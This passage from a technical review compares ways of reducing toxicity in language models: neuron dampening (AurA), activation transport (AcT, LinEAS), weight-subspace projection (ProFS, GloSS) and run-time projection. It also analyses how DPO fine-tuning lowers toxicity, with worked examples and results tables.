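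These are the only two models in the study with gated MLP layers, where the activation is the product f(k_i · x) · (u_i · x). In a separate search over dampening factors, 0.5 was a good compromise for the other models, but 0 (zeroing) was best for Mistral. Suau and colleagues point to the difference in architecture and leave the explanation to future work.

One possible explanation is that dampening a gate can make a neuron more active. In Llama and Mistral, f is the SiLU function, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. Like GELU, it turns strongly negative inputs into numbers close to 0. If k_i · x is −3 and u_i · x is 4, SiLU turns −3 into −0.14, and the activation is about −0.57. If AurA multiplies only k_i · x by 0.4, SiLU turns the resulting −1.2 into −0.28, and the activation nearly doubles in size to −1.11. Zeroing k_i · x always sets the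 activation to 0. This can't account for every neuron, because AurA often dampens u_i · x as well, and in this example multiplying both by 0.4 would shrink the activation to −0.44.

Alternatively, Mistral's toxicity may depend on fewer neurons. Of the three 7-billion-parameter models whose factors Suau and colleagues compare (Mistral, MPT and Falcon), Mistral has the strongest top expert and the fewest experts. Deleting a small set could then remove much of the toxicity and leave the rest of the model intact. Both explanations are untested, and two models are too few to show that gating is the cause. An experiment on one gated model could zero and dampen each of the two factors separately.

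The exception matters because much of the later work uses gated models. For the two gated models in this study, a developer who had the resources to run the search would have removed more toxicity by zeroing.

### How much tuning AurA avoids

Suau and colleagues correctly describe AurA as having no hyperparameters that need adjusting for each model. They used the same rule on all seven models, and it requires only one pass over 2,500 labelled sentences. The dampening factors are also fairly stable for a given kind of data, with a standard error of about 0.03 for neurons that distinguish toxic text at close to chance level.

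However, the method still depends on several choices that are the same for every model, most importantly the set of example sentences. A different definition of toxicity would change every AUROC and therefore every factor. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that AurA works only if the examples cover the relevant kind of abuse. It did little against a few instructions that asked for "unethical" or "foolish" text, which Jigsaw's toxic comments may not represent.

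Suau and colleagues also chose not to search the attention layers for AurA, although Wang, Chen and colleagues lowered toxicity by shifting the outputs of a few attention heads. Suau and colleagues say that a wider search might make AurA more robust on Mistral and Llama 2.

A less obvious choice is pooling, which reduces a neuron's responses across a sentence to one number. AurA uses the largest response. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, compared several options for activation transport (AcT), a related method from the same group at Apple. With the largest response, 1.80% of Gemma-2-2B's continuations were toxic and it scored 47.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. With the average response, the figures were 0.70% and 51.9%, compared with 4.17% and 53.1% for the unmodified model.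 Averaging was clearly better for AcT, but this doesn't show that it would be better for AurA, which uses the numbers differently.

Because AurA has no settings, a developer who finds it too weak can't make it stronger, a limitation that Rodríguez and colleagues criticise. It would be easy to add a strength s by changing the factor to 1 − 2s(AUROC − 0.5), but developers would then have to search for a good value of s.

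### Moving responses into the non-toxic range

AurA pulls every response towards zero, which isn't necessarily a normal value for the neuron. Suppose a neuron's responses are 2, 3 and 4 on three toxic sentences and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on three non-toxic ones. It separates them perfectly, so its AUROC is 1 and AurA sets its response to 0. This is lower than any of its responses to the non-toxic sentences, and later layers may not process it well.

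AcT moves the toxic responses into the range of the non-toxic ones instead. It sorts both sets of n responses in ascending order and finds the straight line that best matches them pair by pair:

T(a) = ωa + β, where ω and β minimise Σ_i (b_(i) − ωa_(i) − β)²

Here a_(i) is the i-th smallest response to toxic text and b_(i) the i-th smallest to non-toxic text. In the example, ω = 0.5 and β = −0.5, which turns 2, 3 and 4 into 0.5, 1 and 1.5. AurA uses the same kind of formula with β = 0 and ω equal to its dampening factor.

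AcT also leaves a response unchanged if it falls outside the range seen on toxic text. A response of 0.7 in the example would stay at 0.7, whereas AurA would still set it to 0. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order, running the model with the earlier changes in place before they fit the next layer. AurA's factors, by contrast, all come from the unmodified model. A strength λ between 0 and 1 mixes the old response with the new one:

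a ← (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

The change is complete at λ = 1. Rodríguez and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that add a vector, because the vector's strength has no natural upper limit.

AcT and AurA were compared by giving two models 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the continuations with the same RoBERTa classifier. The percentages are much lower than AurA's original scores because each prompt had one chance to produce a toxic continuation rather than 25.

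| Model | Method | Layers changed | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | – | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| | AurA | MLP | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0% |
| | AcT | MLP | 1.30% | 14.89 | 51.9% |
| | AcT | Normalisation | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | – | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| | AurA | MLP | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| | AcT | MLP | 2.23% | 10.06 | 61.9% |
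| | AcT | Attention | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

In the main comparison, which uses the best layers for each method, AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma and 4.3 on Llama, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for AurA. But Rodríguez and colleagues report AurA only for MLP layers, while they tried AcT in several places and selected the best. When both methods change Llama's MLP layers, AurA has slightly lower toxicity, although the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. AurA also reduces the MMLU score less than AcT, which lowers it by more than 3 points there. On Llama, AcT's advantage therefore seems to come more from working in attention layers than from the better fit between toxic and non-toxic responses. On Gemma, AcT has lower toxicity even in the MLP layers, but it raises perplexity and lowers MMLU more than AurA does.

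The size of AcT's advantage also depends on which model labels the texts. On Gemma, the classifier's figures show toxicity falling by a factor of 2.0 with AurA and 7.5 with AcT. When Rodríguez and colleagues had an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B label the same texts, it rated 13.4% of the unmodified model's texts as toxic, 9.0% of AurA's and 4.1% of AcT's, which are reductions by factors of about 1.5 and 3.2. AcT is still ahead, but the classifier's figure of 0.56% for AcT is only five or six texts per 1,000, so a few borderline cases can change the ratio considerably.

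### Fitting all layers together

AcT fits each layer without considering how the change will affect the layers after it. LinEAS, short for linear end-to-end activation steering, fits them all at once. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, kept the straight-line formula but learned ω and β for every unit by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. The quantity they minimise is

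loss = Σ over layers and units of (1/n) Σ_i (a_(i) − b_(i))²

Here a_(i) comes from running toxic sentences through the modified model, and b_(i) from running non-toxic sentences through the original. A change in layer 3 therefore counts as harmful if it pushes layer 20 away from its normal responses.

LinEAS needed only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. On Gemma-2-2B, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.00% to 0.73%, while AcT reduced it to 1.60% with the same sentences. On DeepSeek-7B, the two methods were about equal. LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, compared with 16 for AcT.

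The LinEAS paper discusses AurA as earlier work but doesn't include it in the main results, so those results don't directly measure how much LinEAS improves on it. Combining the Gemma figures from the two studies would be unreliable because the prompts, amount of training data and layers all differ.

The paper compares LinEAS with fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which the model received a reward whenever the RoBERTa classifier judged its text non-toxic. This gave fine-tuning an unusual advantage, since the same classifier then graded the results. On the ordinary prompts, LinEAS matched or did slightly better than fine-tuning for the two smaller models. On a harder set of 2,546 prompts, fine-tuning reduced toxicity more in all four models, often by a wide margin. For instance, Qwen-7B produced toxic text for 25.2% of these prompts when unmodified, 15.4% with LinEAS and 6.6% after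 fine-tuning.

LinEAS can also select which units to change. An optional penalty pushes ω towards 1 and β towards 0, the values that leave a unit unchanged, so that only the most useful changes remain. On Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of the available units reduced toxicity as much as changing all of them, and perplexity and MMLU scores improved. This method solves the problem of choosing k better than AurA's threshold does, because it accounts for how units work together. But each unit is an output of a normalisation step and carries information from many neurons, so the result doesn't mean that 1% of neurons cause the toxicity.

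Users still have to tune LinEAS by choosing the penalty strength, layer type and length of training. On Qwen-7B, 100 training steps had little effect on toxicity, while 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model.

### Models that read images

AurA's rule also works in models that take images as well as text. In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied the factor 2(1 − AUROC), AurA's formula rearranged, to MLP layers that process image and text tokens together. They identified the neurons with 2,163 pairs of toxic and non-toxic responses to images, using each neuron's highest activation across both kinds of token. Unlike AurA, their method has an adjustable AUROC threshold, so it requires some tuning. They report that the average rate of harmful responses fell from 45.0% to 4.5%. "Harmful" is much broader here than "toxic", because the test covers fraud, malware and other dangerous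 requests as well as abusive language. The test images were new but came from a benchmark that also supplied some of the images for finding the neurons. The test also seems small, since the rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B are multiples of 4% in most categories, which suggests about 25 examples in each.

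## Removing a toxic subspace from the weights

Zeroing and dampening start from a list of neurons. If toxic output comes from small contributions by thousands of neurons, any short list will miss most of them. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, tested this possibility in GPT-2 medium by amplifying, suppressing and reversing the activations of value vectors. Their 2026 follow-up, *Projecting Out the Malice*, repeated the tests and added Qwen3-0.6B, a small gated model.

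### Amplifying, suppressing and reversing activations

Both papers ranked value vectors by their cosine similarity with a toxicity probe, ran the models on the 1,199 challenge prompts, and scored the first ten generated tokens with Detoxify.

| Change to the activations | GPT-2 medium | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic vectors multiplied by 10 | Toxicity rises quickly | Toxicity rises quickly |
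| "Non-toxic" vectors multiplied by 10 | Toxicity falls | Toxicity falls |
| Top 500 toxic vectors zeroed | Toxicity falls by 0.08 | Toxicity falls by 0.04 |
| All signs set to favour the probe direction | Score close to 1 | Score stays high |
| All signs set to oppose it | Score falls towards 0 | Score close to 0 |

The "non-toxic" vectors are the ones with the lowest cosine similarity, so they are really anti-toxic vectors.

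Zeroing neurons gives the strongest evidence that a short list of them does not account for most of the toxicity. The 2025 paper reports a toxicity score of 0.480 for unmodified GPT-2 medium, so zeroing the 500 neurons with the most toxic value vectors removes only about a sixth of the toxicity. When Duan and colleagues suppressed more vectors, toxicity stayed high or rose again.

They conclude that toxic output comes from a combined bias of the MLP layers towards toxic directions. *Projecting Out the Malice* goes further and argues that the remaining vectors can together reconstruct the toxic direction. This is geometrically possible. Suppose the toxic direction is (1, 0) and two value vectors are (1, 30) and (1, −30). Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with the toxic direction, about as much as expected for a random vector in GPT-2 medium's residual stream, so neither would rank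 near the top by similarity. But if both neurons have an activation of 1, their outputs add up to (2, 0), which points exactly in the toxic direction.

The zeroing test doesn't show that this is what happens. Attention heads also write to the residual stream and could contribute some of the toxicity. Zeroing also has little effect on neurons that are already nearly inactive, as most of GPT-2's top-ranked neurons are on these prompts.

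The sign reversal is also less informative than the scores suggest. Once all the signs favour the probe direction W, the neurons' contributions can no longer cancel, and together they add

Σ_i |m_i| |v_i · W|

to the probe's raw score. No ordinary input would put GPT-2 in this state, because its negative activations are always tiny. The papers give no fluency scores alongside these results, so a toxicity score near 0 could simply mean that the model was producing gibberish.

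### From pairs of texts to a subspace

An edit that blocks a direction for every neuron doesn't need a list. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, had already developed one, which they call ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). It uses 500 of the text pairs that Lee and colleagues built for DPO. For each layer that it edits, ProFS does the following:

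1. It runs both texts of every pair through the model and records one vector for each, t_i for the toxic text and n_i for the non-toxic one.
2. It averages the non-toxic vectors to get the mean μ.
3. It takes the difference d_i = t_i − n_i and removes the part that lies along μ: d_i ← d_i − (d_i · μ / |μ|²) μ.
4. It stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix T and applies singular value decomposition: T = Σ_j s_j a_j b_jᵀ.
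5. It keeps the top k directions and builds the projection matrix P = b_1 b_1ᵀ + … + b_k b_kᵀ.
6. It replaces every value vector v in the layer with (I − P)v, where I is the identity matrix.

Lee and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, but on value vectors that a probe had selected. ProFS applies it to the model's responses to text and needs no probe. The whole edit took about 16 seconds for GPT-2 medium on one graphics processor.

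The differences are useful because the two texts in a pair should share a subject. Uppaal and colleagues treat each vector as a sum of four parts: a multiple of the mean, a toxic part (absent from n_i), a context part and noise. Subtraction cancels the context part if it is the same in both texts, but in practice it cancels only partly. The texts in a pair share a prompt but then diverge, and Uppaal and colleagues note that some of the "toxic" ones aren't toxic. In one pair, a sentence about netball associations continues with a policy on investigations in one text and a cancelled World Series in the other.

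Some of this leftover context appears in layer 14 of GPT-2. There, b_1 projects to strong swear words and b_2 to "damn", "really", "kinda" and "stupid", but b_3 projects to "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and b_4 to "nation", "globalization" and "continent". Even b_2 seems to represent casual speech as much as abuse, so removing it may make the model more formal.

### A projection in two dimensions

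Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the toxic direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Then

P = b bᵀ = [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64] and I − P = [0.64 −0.48; −0.48 0.36]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying a value vector by I − P subtracts its component along b:

| Value vector | Component along b | Vector after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0) |
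| (5, 0) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4) |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | (−4, 3) |
| (0, −5) | −4 | (2.4, −1.8) |

The edit deletes the vector that lies along b, leaves the perpendicular one unchanged, and changes the other two. It also removes the negative component of (0, −5), which opposed the toxic direction.

None of the edited vectors has a component along b, so no combination of them can have one either:

Σ_i m_i (I − P) v_i = (I − P) Σ_i m_i v_i

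The main advantage of this edit over deleting neurons is that the other neurons can't reconstruct the direction, whatever their activations, because the edited value vectors can't write to it.

However, attention heads and unedited layers can still add a component along b. An edited value vector can also still raise a swear word's logit if the word's embedding doesn't lie exactly along b. For example, if e_w = (1, 1), the value vector (5, 0) adds 5 to the word's logit per unit of activation before the edit and 0.8 after it.

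The edit can't be reversed from the edited weights. Both (3, 4) and (6, 8) become (0, 0), and the result doesn't show which one was there before. A developer who may want to undo the edit has to keep a copy of the original model.

### Why the mean direction has to go first

In GPT-2, the mean vector μ projects to commas, "the", "and" and other very common tokens. It is also large, so the slight differences in how much of it toxic and non-toxic texts contain can easily outweigh the toxic part.

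Take two pairs, with the mean along the horizontal axis and toxicity along the vertical one:

- Pair 1: toxic (10, 1), non-toxic (7, 0), difference (3, 1)
- Pair 2: toxic (8, 1), non-toxic (10, 0), difference (−2, 1)

Only the vertical part is consistent, but singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the differences have the largest total squared length. That direction is roughly (1, 0.09), almost exactly the mean. Projecting it out of the weights would damage the model's use of common words and leave toxicity almost unchanged. If we remove the horizontal part first, both differences become (0, 1), and the top direction is the toxic one.

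The method has to project out the mean direction rather than subtract the mean, which is what "centring" usually means. Subtracting μ from both texts in a pair changes nothing, because it cancels when we take their difference. Subtracting the average difference, (0.5, 1), leaves (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0), which removes the toxic part completely.

Uppaal and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium with and without this step. With it, toxicity fell from 0.480 to 0.268 and perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Without it, toxicity fell to 0.099, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model continued "Bloody" with "Sunday" and then a string of punctuation and "c0". Another continuation still contained "sh*t".

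### Choosing the rank and the layers

The number of directions to remove, k, has to balance removing toxic directions against preserving others, such as the one for "nation" and "globalization". Uppaal and colleagues first used ScreeNot, a statistical method that estimates how many singular values stand out from the noise. It usually returned 2 or 3, and sometimes 4 or 5. Because ScreeNot optimises for a different goal, they used its estimates only to narrow the search, then chose k by cross-validation, which ended at 2 for GPT-2 medium and 10 for the larger models. Ten was also the maximum they allowed ScreeNot to return, because they expected toxicity to occupy only a few directions.

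The quality of the directions depends on the number of pairs N. For a single toxic direction and simple random noise, their error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√D

where D is the length of the residual stream. This fits the measurements on GPT-2 medium, where the toxicity score was 0.407 with 5 pairs, 0.306 with 50, 0.268 with 500 and 0.266 with 1,000. Swapping the labels of a pair only reverses the sign of its row in T, which leaves the directions unchanged.

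ProFS edits every layer from a chosen starting point to the last. Uppaal and colleagues start in the middle because earlier work found that lower layers process shallow features and higher ones process meaning. Their own test also showed that editing higher layers preserves perplexity better. For GPT-2 medium, the paper gives the starting layer as 11 in the main text but 15 in an appendix. The effects of editing individual layers add up almost exactly, so editing more layers should remove more toxicity.

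The paper's title refers to a link between ProFS and fine-tuning with DPO. In a simplified linear model, the first DPO update is an average over pairs that mixes the toxic directions with the mean and with noise. ProFS isolates the toxic directions, so Uppaal and colleagues describe it as a denoised version of a single DPO step. The analogy is loose because the toxic directions in their derivation belong to the vectors that enter the weight matrix, whereas the edit removes them from the vectors that come out.

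### One subspace for the whole model

Duan and colleagues object that ProFS finds toxic directions separately in every layer, although some layers barely express toxicity. In those layers, noise outweighs the toxic part of the difference, which would explain why the top directions from GPT-2's first and last layers project to unrelated fragments and common words. Duan and colleagues propose a single subspace for the whole model.

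Part of their evidence is that toxic directions from different layers resemble each other. In GPT-2 medium, the five directions that scored highest for toxic words came from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, and their pairwise cosine similarities were close to 1. The follow-up paper found other toxic directions that were less similar, so a single direction wouldn't be enough.

They also averaged the activations for 1,000 harmless Wikipedia sentences at the first and last layers, then added 100 times the toxic direction from layer 14 to each average. Projecting the results onto the vocabulary gave swear words at both layers. This is much weaker evidence because E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed, so a large enough multiple of d will put d's own top tokens first in any layer, even one that never uses the direction.

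The method, called GloSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), works as follows:

1. It extracts the top k directions from each layer, much as ProFS does, using the outputs of the MLP layer.
2. It projects each direction onto the vocabulary and scores it by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words.
3. It keeps the directions whose score exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations. If the average were 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.10, a setting of 2 would keep only directions with more than a quarter of their top tokens on the list.
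4. It applies principal component analysis, a close relative of singular value decomposition, to the directions it has kept. It then takes the smallest number of components that explain a chosen share of their variance, between 75% and 80% in the 2026 paper.
5. It builds one matrix P from these components and multiplies the value vectors in all the edited layers by I − P.

The edit uses the same formula as ProFS, but P no longer varies by layer, so a direction that is clear only in layer 14 is also removed from the outputs of layer 20.

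The subspaces are small. In the 2025 paper, they have 4 of 1,024 dimensions in GPT-2 medium, 5 of 4,096 in GPT-J, 21 in OPT-6.7B and 45 in Mistral-7B. In the 2026 paper, they have between 5 and 14 dimensions across six models. Both papers take this as evidence that toxicity is low-dimensional, but the method can't return more components than there are directions left after the screening. The 2026 paper also lists the top tokens for each model's subspace, but its lists for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are identical to the 2025 paper's lists for OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B, so they are not usable evidence about the newer models.

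*Projecting Out the Malice* compares the full method with ProFS, with a version that skips the word list, and with the removal of a random subspace of the same size. Each cell gives the toxicity score, then perplexity:

| Model | No edit | ProFS | GloSS | GloSS without the word list | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.6 | 0.317 / 12.5 | 0.253 / 11.4 | 0.298 / 15.2 | 0.462 / 13.8 |
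| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.7 | 0.227 / 10.8 | 0.214 / 10.1 | 0.248 / 10.4 | 0.473 / 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 / 9.7 | 0.296 / 11.6 | 0.245 / 11.2 | 0.305 / 12.5 | 0.413 / 12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 / 15.8 | 0.231 / 18.8 | 0.228 / 17.4 | 0.267 / 17.7 | 0.414 / 17.6 |

Removing a random subspace raises perplexity about as much as removing the toxic one, and considerably more in Qwen3-8B, but it barely changes toxicity. This control is good evidence that the method has found directions that matter for toxic output.

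The case for a global subspace is weaker. Without the word list, GloSS had a higher toxicity score than ProFS in three of these four models. Most of its advantage seems to come from screening the directions for toxic words, and ProFS could use the same screening. The comparison is also uneven for the Qwen models, because GloSS edited more layers (16 to 48 in Qwen3-14B, compared with 25 to 48 for ProFS). In Gemma, where both edited the same layers, toxicity differed by only 0.003, though GloSS did less damage to perplexity.

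The word list also limits which toxic directions GloSS can find. GloSS would discard a candidate direction that promotes contempt in polite language, because few of its top tokens would be on the list. The paper notes that a classifier's scores could replace the list.

GloSS still requires a choice of layers. In most of the models in the 2025 paper, editing fewer layers left more toxicity but raised perplexity less. In Mistral-7B, whose normal perplexity is 7.5, editing from layer 3 onwards raised it to 9.7, but editing layer 2 as well raised it to 231.7. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the model's sensitivity to early edits but don't explain what is special about layer 2.

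### Removing the projection at run time

A developer can remove the toxic component from the residual stream while the model runs, instead of changing what the MLP layers can write. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* uses the formula h ← h − βPh, where h is the final hidden state, Ph is its toxic component, and β sets how much of that component is subtracted.

It builds P from the model's own toxic output rather than from paired texts. The researchers had each model continue 2,000 prompts and scored the continuations with a classifier. They then masked one token at a time and marked a token y as toxic if masking it lowered the score enough. For each marked token, they computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to h, the direction in which a small change to h raises that probability fastest. They scaled these gradients to length 1 and took their top singular directions.

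If h goes straight to the output matrix, as it does in the paper's formula, this gradient is

e_y − Σ_u p(u) e_u

It is the toxic token's embedding minus the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings. The subspace therefore consists mostly of the embeddings of abusive words that the model generated, and is a more elaborate version of the ten-word direction that Yang and colleagues tried.

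In Mistral-7B, the researchers applied the projection to one layer at a time. Editing early and middle layers had little effect on toxicity, editing late layers had a clear effect, and editing the last layer had the largest. This is expected, since they derived the directions from the last layer. Later layers can also restore a component removed halfway through the network.

Editing the weights of the last MLP layer stops only that layer from writing in the toxic directions, and what earlier layers wrote remains. Projecting the final hidden state, in contrast, removes the toxic component whether it came from an MLP layer, an attention head or the prompt. This difference would explain why ProFS and GloSS edit many layers while run-time projection works well with one layer.

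| Model | No intervention | Run-time projection | ProFS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.504 / 7.7 | 0.314 / 9.2 | 0.348 / 8.9 | 0.297 / 9.2 |
| GPT-J | 0.509 / 13.4 | 0.362 / 15.3 | 0.423 / 16.0 | 0.340 / 17.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.543 / 30.0 | 0.539 / 30.2 | 0.245 / 33.5 | 0.246 / 34.2 |

Each cell again gives toxicity, then perplexity. On the two larger models, combining the methods reduced toxicity further, so each removes something the other misses. On GPT-2 medium, run-time projection did almost nothing. The choice of directions or strength is a more likely cause than the one the paper suggests, which is that smaller models lack the capacity for this kind of control. Lee and colleagues nearly halved the same model's toxicity by subtracting a probe vector at the last layer.

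Run-time projection is easier to adjust than a weight edit. In Mistral-7B, toxicity fell steadily as β increased, but perplexity rose sharply once β reached about 0.7, so the researchers chose 0.5. They also tested a version that intervened more strongly when a classifier predicted toxicity. It reduced the toxicity score to 0.286 with a perplexity of 8.6, better on both measures than constant projection at the last layer.

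The price is that the software running the model has to include the extra step. At the last layer, a constant projection can be made permanent after all, because

E(h − βPh) = (E − βEP)h

so replacing the output matrix E with E − βEP has the same effect. (In a model that uses one matrix for input and output embeddings, the developer would have to store a separate copy for the output.) The classifier-gated version can't be reduced to a fixed matrix.

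### Value vectors that are toxic in one direction and anti-toxic in another

Yang and colleagues object that a value vector can point along one toxic direction and against another, which is relevant to any edit that removes several directions at once. They found no more such vectors than expected by chance, but their geometric argument is sound.

Suppose b_1 promotes swear words and b_2 promotes milder insults. A neuron's value vector has a component of 2 along b_1 and −1 along b_2, and its activation is 1.5. If the embeddings of the two kinds of word lie along these directions, the neuron adds 3 to the logits of swear words and subtracts 1.5 from those of insults. Removing both directions lowers the logits of swear words by 3 but raises those of insults by 1.5, which multiplies the insults' unnormalised probability by about 4.5.

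For a whole layer, the effect of removing b_j depends on the total

Σ_i m_i (b_j · v_i)

If the total is positive, the layer promotes toxic words and removing the direction helps. If it is negative, the layer suppresses them and removing the direction makes toxic output more likely. The objection is therefore a serious problem for methods that sort neurons into toxic and non-toxic. It is less serious for projection, which doesn't classify neurons, although projection always removes the suppression along with the promotion.

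The edits lowered toxicity on the challenge prompts, so they must have removed more promotion of toxic text than suppression of it. On ordinary prompts, the MLP layers may mostly suppress swear words, and an edit could weaken that suppression. Comparing toxicity scores on harmless prompts before and after the edit would show whether it does.

A one-sided rule would avoid the problem by removing the component only when it points towards toxic words:

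h ← h − max(0, b · h) b

This has to happen at run time, since the sign of b · h depends on the input. Someone also has to decide whether b or −b is the toxic direction. Multiplying by I − P removes the component along b regardless of its sign.

Neither rule distinguishes abuse from a description of abuse. *Projecting Out the Malice* includes a prompt that breaks off as a woman describes what a man did with his hand. Most of the unedited models continue with a sexual assault. In five of the six edited models, the man goes for her wallet, phone or purse instead, so the edit has turned an allegation of assault into one of theft. The paper presents these continuations as successful examples, and their toxicity scores are low.

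## What preference fine-tuning changes, and how much of it toxic neurons explain

Weight edits such as ProFS and GloSS remove directions identified in advance, but the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) includes no such directions. DPO could still lower toxicity by weakening the same toxic value vectors, or it could work in some other way. Researchers have compared models before and after DPO to try to find out which.

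### Small changes throughout the network

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium on about 6,000 of their 24,576 text pairs, stopping when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. The cosine similarity between the old and new weights was above 0.99 in every part of the network, including the embeddings, attention heads and MLP layers. The toxic value vectors had barely changed either, so the model could still produce abuse if something activated them strongly.

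The training settings partly explain why the changes were so small. The learning rate was 0.000001, and training on 6,000 pairs in batches of four takes about 1,500 updates. The optimiser, RMSprop, keeps a typical step close to the learning rate, so even a weight that moved in the same direction at every update would change by only about 0.0015. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were also small because DPO penalises the model for departing from the frozen original.

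The toxic neurons nevertheless became less active after DPO. Lee and colleagues measured this by having both models generate 20 tokens for each of the 1,199 challenge prompts and averaging the activations of the toxic value vectors. They also took 295 prompts that GPT-2 normally continues with "sh*t" and applied the output matrix after each step of the network to see where the word gained probability. The largest gains came in MLP layers, and these gains were much smaller after DPO.

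A neuron's activation is f(k · x), and the key vectors k had hardly changed, so the difference had to come from the residual stream x. Lee and colleagues measured it just before each MLP layer:

δ = x_DPO − x_original

At layer 19, the shift δ in the residual stream pointed in much the same direction for different prompts, and the shifted residual streams activated neuron 770 less often. "A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" describes δ as an offset that moves the residual stream away from the regions where toxic neurons activate.

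### How inactive neurons can shift the residual stream

To find the source of the offset, Lee and colleagues looked at how the value vectors in earlier layers had moved. To their surprise, most value vectors in the layers shortly before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to δ.

The explanation lies in the sign of the activations. If DPO changes a neuron's activation from m to m′ and its value vector from v to v′, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream changes by

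m′v′ − mv = m(v′ − v) + (m′ − m)v′

In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative m, so the first term reverses the movement of the value vector. If the vector moves against δ, it pushes the residual stream along δ.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, a neuron has an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves its value vector by (−0.02, 0). The neuron's contribution changes by only (0.002, 0), but 5,000 such neurons together shift the residual stream by (10, 0). Now take a toxic neuron in a later layer with the key vector (−0.3, 0.5). If the residual stream there was (4, 8) before DPO, the dot product was 2.8 and GELU gave an activation of about 2.79. After the shift, the residual stream is (14, 8), the dot product is −0.2 and the activation is about −0.08. The toxic neuron is now almost inactive, although its own weights haven't changed.

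This works only if most neurons are inactive. A neuron with an activation of 2 and the same change in its value vector would contribute (−0.04, 0), canceling out 20 of the inactive ones. In GPT-2 medium, 87% of neurons have a negative average activation on these prompts, so inactive neurons outnumber active ones. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral, only about half of neurons have a negative average activation, and their negative activations can be large. To contribute along δ, a value vector in those models would have to move against δ if its activation is negative and along δ if it is positive. Lee and colleagues traced the shift only in GPT-2 medium, so their account of its source may not apply to the other models.

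Even in GPT-2, they measured the direction in which the value vectors moved, but not how much of δ this movement caused. They report that the weights changed by less than 0.00001 on average, measured as a norm. If this norm is the length of the change in a whole value vector, then the changes in the 77,824 neurons before layer 19 could shift the residual stream by at most about 0.13 while those neurons are inactive. That is probably too little to switch off a toxic neuron. If the norm refers to single weights, the limit is about 32 times higher. Changed activations (the second term) and attention heads could also have contributed to δ.

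### What amplifying toxic neurons can prove

Lee and colleagues supported their account by enlarging the key vectors of seven toxic neurons tenfold in the DPO model, which restored the original level of toxicity. In *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an early version of their study of DPO, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) object that such a large amplification pushes the neurons far beyond their activations before DPO. It would probably make any model more toxic, much like adding a toxic vector to the residual stream, so the experiment doesn't prove that DPO works by weakening these neurons.

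They repeated the experiment with smaller factors. Doubling the seven keys raised the score from 0.208 to 0.487, above the original 0.453, so a tenfold increase isn't necessary. But doubling could push the neurons beyond their former activations. Setting the seven neurons in the DPO model to their exact activations from before DPO would be a more direct test.

The two teams also disagree about the side effects of the tenfold increase. Lee and colleagues report a perplexity of 23.3, the same as for the DPO model, while Yang and colleagues report 37.3.

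### Giving toxic neurons their activations after DPO

In the published version of their study, Yang and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much of DPO's effect depends on toxic neurons. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier account, is one of its authors. They took an unmodified model, selected a set of neurons, and set each one to the average activation it has in the DPO model. The average covers all 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. Everything else in the model stayed the same. The share of DPO's effect that the patch reproduces is

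(score without intervention − score after patching) / (score without intervention − score after DPO)

They patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the toxicity probe, and scored the output with Detoxify:

| Model | No intervention | 256 neurons patched | DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
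| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

They also patched only the neurons with a toxic word among their ten nearest tokens. In GPT-2 medium, 59 neurons met this criterion, and patching them reproduced 19.7% of DPO's effect, most of what patching the full set of 256 achieved. In the other three models, between 3 and 14 neurons met it, and patching them reproduced at most 2% of the effect.

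Yang and colleagues conclude that dampened toxic neurons only partly explain DPO's effect. That seems right, especially for Llama and Gemma, although the exact shares are less certain. Gemma's drop of 0.006 equals about seven of the 1,199 continuations going from a score of 1 to 0. For Mistral, an appendix gives the DPO model's score as 0.221 rather than 0.191, which would make the share 18.2%.

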